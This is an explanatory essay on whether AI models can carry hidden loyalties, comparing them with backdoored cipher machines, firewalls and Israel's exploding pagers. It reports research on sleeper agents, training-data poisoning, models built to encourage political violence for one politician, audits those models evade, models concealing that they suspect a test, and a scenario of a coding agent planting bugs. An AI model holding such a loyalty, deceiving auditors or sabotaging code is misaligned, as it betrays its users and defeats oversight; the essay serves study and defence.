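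ANOM is the exception, but the police ran it, and the people who went to prison were its users and sellers. Frutiger and Bühler, the press's two main sources on Crypto AG, both lost their jobs there.

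## Has a hidden loyalty been built into an AI model?

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in their *Sleeper Agents* experiments that a hidden behaviour with a trigger can survive the safety training developers use to remove bad behaviour. Training a model on prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour could hide it instead of removing it.

Since then, researchers have deliberately built secret loyalties into small AI models. These loyalties are narrow, but most black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to detect them. Some widely used models have also deferred to one person's views or written weaker code for certain users, though nobody has shown that anyone intended this.

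### One trigger, one response

The narrowest kind of backdoor in an AI model pairs a fixed trigger with a fixed response. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant one. The number stayed roughly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could compromise a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since some models are far bigger than those tested. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters.

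DeepSeek-R1 was also the target of a real attack. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories that the model trained on, which let users get around its safety rules.

A simple backdoor differs from a loyalty because it doesn't require the model to recognise anyone's interests. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a simple backdoor for comparison. When a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", the model replied that it loved a certain politician. It learned to do this every time from fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas a loyalty to the same politician took about 60,000 examples and worked only about 70% of the time. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 documents how much poisoned data a loyalty would need.

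### How well can auditors find a simple backdoor?

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on this question in a programme called TrojAI. Its evaluators prepared thousands of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Competing teams wrote detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen. Unlike a black-box auditor, these detectors could examine a model's weights.

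The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives mixed results. In one round with large language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, detection was only slightly worse for weaker backdoors. Twelve models is a small sample, but difficulty detecting unreliable backdoors would matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with an unreliable one.

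BAIT, the method that won the language-model rounds, looks for the hidden response. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will usually finish it once given the first word, whatever the user asked. BAIT therefore tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for one that the model continues with unusual certainty. It would find no fixed sentence in a secretly loyal model that worded its advice differently each time.

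Evaluators also tested whether a model's internal activity shows when a backdoor is active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test averaged 0.998 when the model was trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. Building the test required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor would not have.

Clean models caused false alarms because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that behave like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". They also consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because part of it may remain after a repair. TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, which are the kinds of model that a principal would most want to control.

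### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first built with narrow secret loyalties. They started from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models they built were loyal to a politician whose name they withhold. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards political violence or sabotage. With other users they behaved like ordinary assistants.

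The researchers tested the models on new conversations, written by a different AI from those that wrote the training conversations. All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations when the user supported the politician without being extreme, and at most once in 100 when an extreme user supported someone else. A cruder 7-billion-parameter version, trained for comparison, was much less selective. It showed the loyalty to 22% of the moderate users and 19% of those who supported someone else, mostly when that person was a similar politician.

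The audits used five techniques. The auditor could:

- ask the model directly about its loyalty;
- write the beginning of a confession for the model to finish;
- write the beginning of some private notes for it to finish;
- remove the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text;
- let the model write both sides of the conversation.

The researchers repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge. They collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level, or 450 per level across the three main models.

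| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | 18% for the 7-billion model |

The level 3 result is surprising because the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. But without knowing the principal, the auditor had to guess which politician to mention, and the models rarely activate for the wrong one. The zeros are convincing for the questions Lamerton and Roger asked, but they wrote only ten prompts for each technique and level, so a better prompt might have succeeded.

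Confessions are also unreliable evidence. Models under pressure often invent a hidden loyalty to satisfy a leading question. Lamerton and Roger used another AI to judge the answers and checked every one it flagged. Across all the audits, only 71 of the 106 flagged answers revealed the real loyalty. The original Qwen models never produced a confession that passed this check.

The researchers also used Petri, an AI program that holds long conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. At the first four levels, Petri's scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the researchers read the conversations themselves and saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them, depending on the model. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, apparently because it was bad at refusing extreme requests.

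An auditor therefore needs a comparison as well as a suspicious answer. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names, the share of revealing answers fell from 18% to between 4% and 8%. An auditor can use this comparison to confirm a suspicion about a particular principal, but finding the principal could take a very long search. With 1,000 possible principals, 50 possible activating conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need a million conversations. A government might be able to afford that for an important model, but the search would still fail if the right pair was not among those tested.

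*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a similar approach from a July 2026 hackathon, where a participant audited a small model that was loyal to an undisclosed principal. The model gave only denials when questioned directly. The participant then gave it business scenarios that were identical except for the company's name. The model recommended strict scrutiny of one company, but it excused another's market dominance and suggested a public relations strategy for it. This was one person's weekend project on one model, and the participant thinks more research is needed to show that the method is reliable.

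### What the training data revealed

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial AI model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

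| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | How often the loyalty activated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 55.5% |

Even in the weakest of these results, one of only three flagged conversations was poisoned, which would give a developer a reason to investigate. But the monitor probably missed many others, since a random 100 conversations from the first mixture should include about 12 poisoned ones, and only five got the top rating.

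This was also a fairly easy test, because the poisoned conversations encouraged violence, which an AI monitor can recognise, and they made up a large share of the data. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among a billion, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of containing any of them, so the developer would have to screen the whole collection. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to use training data that looks harmless. A customer who receives only the finished model usually has no training data to inspect.

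The experiment leaves open whether an auditor with access to the weights could find the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger think methods that use the weights may succeed where theirs failed, and they encourage others to try them on these models. They also concede that the loyalty is especially narrow and that an attacker with more resources could make it activate more reliably.

### Suspicious behaviour in released models

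In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. That is plausible, because a model with information linking it to Musk's company might base its answers on his opinions.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the Grok case as one reason to take the threat seriously. Grok gave one person's views special weight without telling its users. But a secret loyalty has to be instilled on purpose, and nobody has shown that this happened with Grok.

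Two American companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code for certain users. Both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. The first study, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. The model produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt did not describe a customer, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

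CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out to 43%. The increase is also one of the larger differences among 120 descriptions, each with only 250 answers, so chance may explain part of it. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have led the model to form negative associations with certain groups. The model might then unintentionally write less secure code when a prompt mentioned them. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence for this explanation either.

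The second study, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compared four Chinese models with an American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the customer as a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, and the score of the fourth, Kimi K2.5, did not change. Claude's score fell by 18%.

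These percentages are less certain than they look. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the models refused so many tasks that the company could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and types of customer. One might also expect the models to behave alike if Beijing had ordered them to sabotage American code, but they did not all do so.

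Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work, and cites Huawei as the precedent. Booz Allen is a large government contractor and promotes its own ability to test foreign models, so it could profit from such a policy.

The political refusals are clearer. Booz Allen asked the models to build tools for US agencies, in one version aimed at China and in another at Russia. It reports in an appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". This does not match the company's chart, in which no model refused more than 80% of the China-related tasks on average. Even so, the difference between the China and Russia versions suggests that the models specifically protect Chinese political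 interests.

An open refusal is poor evidence of a secret loyalty, because the user can see it. Banerjee and Aarne similarly consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. Weaker code is more worrying because the user may not notice it. But in one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 reasoned that its rules forbade helping with any military system, then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. A conflict between a general rule and a request could therefore produce bad code without any loyalty to China.

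### What nobody has shown

As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have shown a broad secret loyalty, in which a model looks after its principal's interests in any relevant situation and uses its own judgement about how. The closest examples are toy models. The small models in ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi over its rival. Some of them need no trigger and vary their response to fit the conversation, so they are broader in form than Lamerton and Roger's models, but their loyalty is only a preference between two soft drinks. The models in xero91's *secret loyalty organisms* slant their answers in a principal's favour on one narrow topic at a time.

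Favouring a brand in conversation requires much less of a model than planning on someone's behalf. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also distinguishes subtly favouring an entity from reasoning strategically about how to advance its interests. A convincing demonstration of secret loyalty would need a model that served its principal in kinds of work its training had not covered. For example, a model that had learned to favour a foreign ministry in trade advice might start weakening rival candidates' job applications without being trained to. The model in such a demonstration would also have to stop when the principal's interests were not at stake, and hide what it was doing from an auditor who knew where to look.

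Researchers in the field treat hidden loyalties as a future danger. Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon say in the description of their research programme (MATS, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*) that narrow loyalties already exist, and they aim to prepare for the time when catastrophic ones become possible. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might soon acquire them. The public record can't rule out a secret attempt, because a state or company that had succeeded would have no reason to publish the result.

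## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

No public study has shown a broad secret loyalty in an AI model, so the older products are the best available evidence on how long someone could hide one. But a model differs from a cipher machine or a firewall in several ways, some of which help the principal and some of which help the people looking for the loyalty.

### Listening and acting

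Most of the compromised products only supplied information, and someone at the CIA or the FBI still had to read it and decide what to do. Even in the SolarWinds attack, where the backdoor could run programs, people gave the commands. An AI agent can decide what to do and then do it, for example by approving a payment or changing a program, which makes it more useful to a hidden principal.

The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 are the clearest older example of a product that acted for its hidden maker. Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had sold them to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, through shell companies and under the brand of an unwitting Taiwanese firm. *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024) summarises what two retired Israeli agents said about the operation on American television.

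Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the operation began in 2015, when Mossad started getting walkie-talkies into Lebanon. They contained a hidden explosive and a transmission system that gave Israel complete access to Hezbollah's communications. For nine years Israel only listened and kept the explosive in reserve.

Hezbollah's pagers were built with six grams of plastic explosive between two battery cells, according to a Reuters investigation republished as The Times of Israel's *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*. The makers replaced the usual metal detonator with a strip of flammable material that X-rays could not detect. Because no such battery was on the market, they also created fake online shops and forum posts about it in case Hezbollah looked it up. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. It later noticed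 that the batteries ran down too fast, but it was still handing out pagers hours before they exploded.

Hezbollah's members carried about 5,000 of the pagers when Israel set them off. The pagers, and the walkie-talkies that Israel set off the next day, killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, by Reuters' count. The explosions also revealed the sabotage. One of the agents told his interviewer, "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that." The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* dates the first pager deliveries to autumn 2023, and Reuters dates them to early 2024, so the sabotage stayed secret for less than a year.

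A secretly loyal AI agent could act many times without exposing itself, because it could choose actions that look like ordinary mistakes. A coding agent might leave one exploitable bug among hundreds of accidental ones. The ability to act therefore makes a secret loyalty more useful to the principal, and the loyalty becomes harder to hide only if the principal wants something dramatic.

Three US officials told Axios that Israel set off Hezbollah's pagers because it feared discovery (*Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation*, 2024). One called it a "use it or lose it moment". Israel Hayom's *The reason behind Israel's pager attack against Hezbollah* (2024), citing the *New York Times*, adds that suspicious Hezbollah members had sent several devices to Iran for inspection. A principal who learns that auditors suspect a model might likewise use it while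 that is still possible. A developer with serious suspicions therefore has a reason to cut the model off from important systems before starting a long investigation.

### A goal instead of a fixed instruction

The maker of a fixed backdoor can easily check that it works. The NSA, for example, only had to decrypt a message from one of Crypto AG's machines. A broad loyalty is harder to check because it depends on the model's judgement. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the model has to know who its principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose a suitable action. A mistake at any of these steps could waste the opportunity or expose the loyalty.

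Training may also teach the wrong lesson. If a foreign ministry trains a model to favour it in trade advice, the model might instead learn to favour governments in general, or to mislead all its users, and people would soon notice. Researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code found that the models also endorsed violence and said that AIs should enslave humans. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built mostly stayed within its limits. But they had trained the model on many examples of when not to act, whereas a broad loyalty has to work in situations for which nobody wrote examples.

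The principal would also find it hard to confirm that the training had worked, since the situations that matter most may be impossible to rehearse. A principal who gave real power to an apparently loyal model could discover that it was pursuing another goal. If the principal did have a reliable test for loyalty, auditors might find the same test.

If the training succeeds, though, the model's judgement is a great advantage. The SolarWinds intruders chose victims by the names of their networks, and activated their backdoor at a company that makes windows and doors. A loyal model could instead read the documents in front of it and work out whose they were. It could also give a worried user a plausible explanation for a strange result, as the mathematician Kjell-Ove Widman did for Crypto AG, so fewer people would need to know the secret. A broad loyalty is therefore probably easier to use than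 a backdoor, although it is harder to create.

### Equations and weights

Two Microsoft researchers were able to demonstrate the danger in Dual EC from its published equations, without inside information. A secret loyalty is easier to hide in an AI model's weights because no document states what a particular weight should be, so an auditor who reads all of them has nothing to check them against.

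Researchers who try to understand models from the inside have also become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

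Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, an auditor would still have to work out how a loyalty arises from many neurons acting together.

On the other hand, many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not read Widman's thoughts. But this advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

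Auditors can partly make up for this by examining a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model being studied to describe a list of numbers in words, and another copy to recover the numbers from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain real information about the activity. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

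In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The tool also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Detecting such unstated suspicion would be useful against a secretly loyal model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

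*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers found the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls in a similar way, by comparing two versions of the software. But the method needs a clean version to compare against, and there may not be one if the attacker poisoned the model's original training.

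A broad loyalty may even be easier to find inside a model than a fixed backdoor. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that a broadly loyal model may have to evaluate on every task whether to help its principal, which could leave traces in its internal activity even when it does not act on the loyalty. If a password activates the loyalty, the traces might appear only after someone enters it.

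Developers can also copy a model and test it as often as they like. If a secretly loyal model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance of at least one lapse in 30,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 95%. But the tester also has to recognise the lapse, which may look like a mistake. And if the model can tell a test from real work, it may never misbehave in tests, however many the developer runs.

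### How long a model lasts

Governments kept some Crypto AG machines for decades, while AI developers often replace a model within a year. To last, a secret loyalty would have to survive further training and then pass to each new model. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each replacement, it would have a 33% chance of surviving five and an 11% chance of surviving ten. The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls did not have to be relearned in this way, because Juniper copied it from each release to the next.

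Later training can erase what earlier training put in, so an attacker would prefer to tamper with a model at the very end of training. But developers keep updating models after release, so the attacker can't be sure which training run will be the last. The attacker could instead train the model to protect its loyalty from later changes, but this is more work and gives auditors something else to look for. However, *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training does not always remove hidden behaviours, so later training may not be much of an obstacle.

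To pass its loyalty to a successor, a model would have to influence the successor's training data, its design, its weights or the rules that guide its training. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* calls this step a predictable chokepoint. A developer can guard a few places in the training process more closely than it can check every piece of advice a model gives. The defence could still fail if the AI systems guarding those places were disloyal.

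The same article describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, which shows that inspecting training data may reveal little. Researchers told a Google model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every obvious reference to the country and trained other models on the rest. Those models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still became pro-British. Neither filtering by an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked nor rewriting every answer stopped it. Liking a country is far simpler than planning on its behalf, and nobody knows whether a strategic loyalty could spread this way.

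A principal may not need the loyalty to last. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that Chinese intelligence has corrupted by putting poisoned examples in public code repositories. The agent adds subtle bugs only to software that looks American. The company discovers the tampering after nine months, but every system updated in that time is suspect, and replacing the agent does not repair the code. The short life of AI models is therefore a bigger obstacle to someone who wants decades of influence than to someone who wants to do a lot of damage quickly.

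### Who else could use it

Anyone who steals the key to a backdoor can use it, and the intruder at Juniper made a new key instead of stealing one. A secret loyalty is harder to take over, because someone who steals a copy of a model loyal to a foreign ministry gets a model that still acts for the ministry.

This protection depends on how the model recognises its principal. If it relies on a password, anyone who steals the password can give it orders. It could instead look for facts that only the principal should know, or for the principal's writing style. Auditors could imitate the principal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Crypto AG's customers had no similar test, because the machines did not respond to the company's secret owners. An attacker who expected the test could train the model to ignore simple claims of identity, so the imitation would have to be convincing.

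Auditors would also have to decide whom to imitate. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* notes that only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people might plausibly be principals. A fixed trigger, by contrast, could be almost any string of characters. But auditors can check a possible trigger with one question, while checking for loyalty to a possible principal takes tests in many different situations.

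The principal could guard against impersonators by using a model that takes no orders and acts on its own understanding of the principal's interests. But the model would miss any change of plan that the principal kept secret. The CIA and the BND repeatedly changed their minds about which allies should get secure machines, and in 1994 the CIA bought out the BND. A model loyal to both agencies would have had trouble learning about these changes.

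A secret loyalty also gives investigators a suspect, because it favours someone in particular. Juniper's altered constant, by contrast, contained no clue to who had chosen it. But a rival could frame someone by training a model to be loyal to them, and a model can accidentally come to favour the head of the company that made it, as Grok may have done.

### Reading secrets and taking power

None of the older products gave its operator control of a state. The Americans decrypted most of Iran's messages in 1988, but the Iranian government remained in power. Israel's pagers injured thousands of people in one day, but Israel still followed with air strikes and a ground invasion.

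The fact that no cipher machine has helped anyone seize a country is weak reassurance about the AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because a cipher machine could never command troops and an AI system might. The cases do support an early step in the coup argument, that someone can hide a backdoor in a product governments trust. They are not evidence for the later steps, in which armies hand over enough work to AI for a secretly loyal model to carry out a coup, and the model succeeds.

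A principal inside an AI company would also lack some of the protection that Crypto AG's owners, the CIA and BND, had. Swiss intelligence withheld what it knew from the police, and the two agencies could pay for front companies and lawsuits. A company executive may have no state help, but could control the training process and decide who gets to investigate it.

### Would rival models expose a loyalty?

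A principal who corrupts one company's models has probably not corrupted its rivals' models. A government could therefore give the same task to models from several companies and investigate when one gives a suspicious answer. Suppose a principal has a 5% chance of corrupting each of three companies. If the chances are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 1 in 8,000.

The history of cipher machines casts doubt on that independence. Western intelligence services had some control over so many makers that a customer who left Crypto AG, as Egypt did, could end up buying from another maker under their influence. In the AI example, if a principal had a 2% chance of reaching all three companies by a common route, the risk would be at least 2%, which is 160 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

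AI companies share routes of this kind. They may train on the same public text and code, or on text that a rival's model wrote. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, a preference passed from a Google model to an OpenAI model. A government could also pressure several companies at once. If one company got far ahead, its rivals' models might be too weak to check its work.

But even one independent supplier can make a big difference. The NSA could read very little of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, the Swiss firm that refused to cooperate. AI customers can also compare different models' answers to the same question, whereas a ministry that owned two cipher machines could not tell from the encrypted messages which one was weak. Honest models often disagree too, though, so a small bias could go unnoticed. Comparing models should work better against an executive at a single company than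 against a state that can influence several.

### Would one discovery be enough?

Another hopeful argument is that investigators need to catch each principal only once. If an AI company finds that an employee has instilled a loyalty, it can dismiss the employee, call the police and train the model again. An accidental fault, by contrast, might recur in the next training run.

Crypto AG is a strong counterexample, since the CIA kept the company until 2018 even though former employees Peter Frutiger and Hans Bühler had made accusations decades earlier. No customer could dismiss the CIA, and Swiss prosecutors eventually closed their case. A retired Israeli agent was similarly untroubled by the exposure of the pagers, saying, "We've already moved on to the next thing."

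Exposure did have some consequences, even for states. The BND left Crypto AG partly because the risk of discovery had grown, and the NSA lost influence over international standards because of the Dual EC affair. But neither agency stopped spying, and a state that loses one means of access can look for another.

The argument is much stronger when the principal is an ordinary employee than when it is a state. A chief executive falls in between, because he or she is subject to the law but may be able to dismiss whoever makes the discovery, as Crypto AG's chief executive did when he fired Frutiger. So the evidence has to reach someone who has power over the principal and is willing to use it.

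### Which routes to exposure carry over to AI?

Leaked documents exposed Crypto AG and ended Dual EC's use as a standard, and they could well expose a secretly loyal AI too. Whoever instils the loyalty has to prepare data and run training, which can leave logs. If they have an AI do the work, they must give it instructions, probably in ordinary language. Lamerton and Roger found some of their poisoned conversations by checking the training data. Their black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor knew who the principal was, and often missed the loyalty even then. A company's own staff could check its training data, much as Juniper's staff reviewed their code, but this would be of little use if the principal controlled the review.

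Human whistleblowers may become rarer. Frutiger learned Crypto AG's secret because the company needed engineers. If AI systems do most of the work of building new models, fewer people will be in a position to notice a secret loyalty.

Outside researchers can examine an AI model whose weights are public, much as they analyzed Juniper's software, although they may not know how to interpret what they find. With a closed model, they can usually only query it, so the comparison with Juniper holds only in part.

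Customer complaints would probably be even less effective against a secretly loyal AI than they were against Crypto AG. Several governments proved that Crypto AG's ciphers were weak, whereas one biased answer from an AI model proves very little. The developer might also train the model to stop the behaviour users reported without removing its loyalty, much as the NSA could still read Crypto AG's repaired ciphers.

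The xz backdoor slowed logins by half a second, and side effects like this exposed it. A language model usually does about the same amount of calculation for each word whatever its motives, and it doesn't have to contact its principal, so timing and network traffic would reveal little. The pagers suggest another check. An expert consulted by Reuters noticed that their batteries stored much less energy than batteries of that weight should. An auditor could look for a similar gap between an AI model's ability and its performance, such as a model that programs well but writes unusually weak login code for one group of customers. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen looked for gaps of this kind in Chinese models, but a gap alone doesn't show that anyone intended it.

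FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor by tracing a break-in to its source. Companies could investigate an AI model the same way if they kept detailed records of what it did. They would also have to consider sabotage early. The first people to investigate SolarWinds' software were looking for an accidental flaw, and bugs written by an AI model would give investigators even more reason to assume an accident.

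The FBI and Israel both revealed their own secret operations, the FBI by announcing it and Israel by setting off the bombs. Someone who used a secretly loyal AI to seize power might also reveal its loyalty in the process, but by then it could be too late for anyone to respond.
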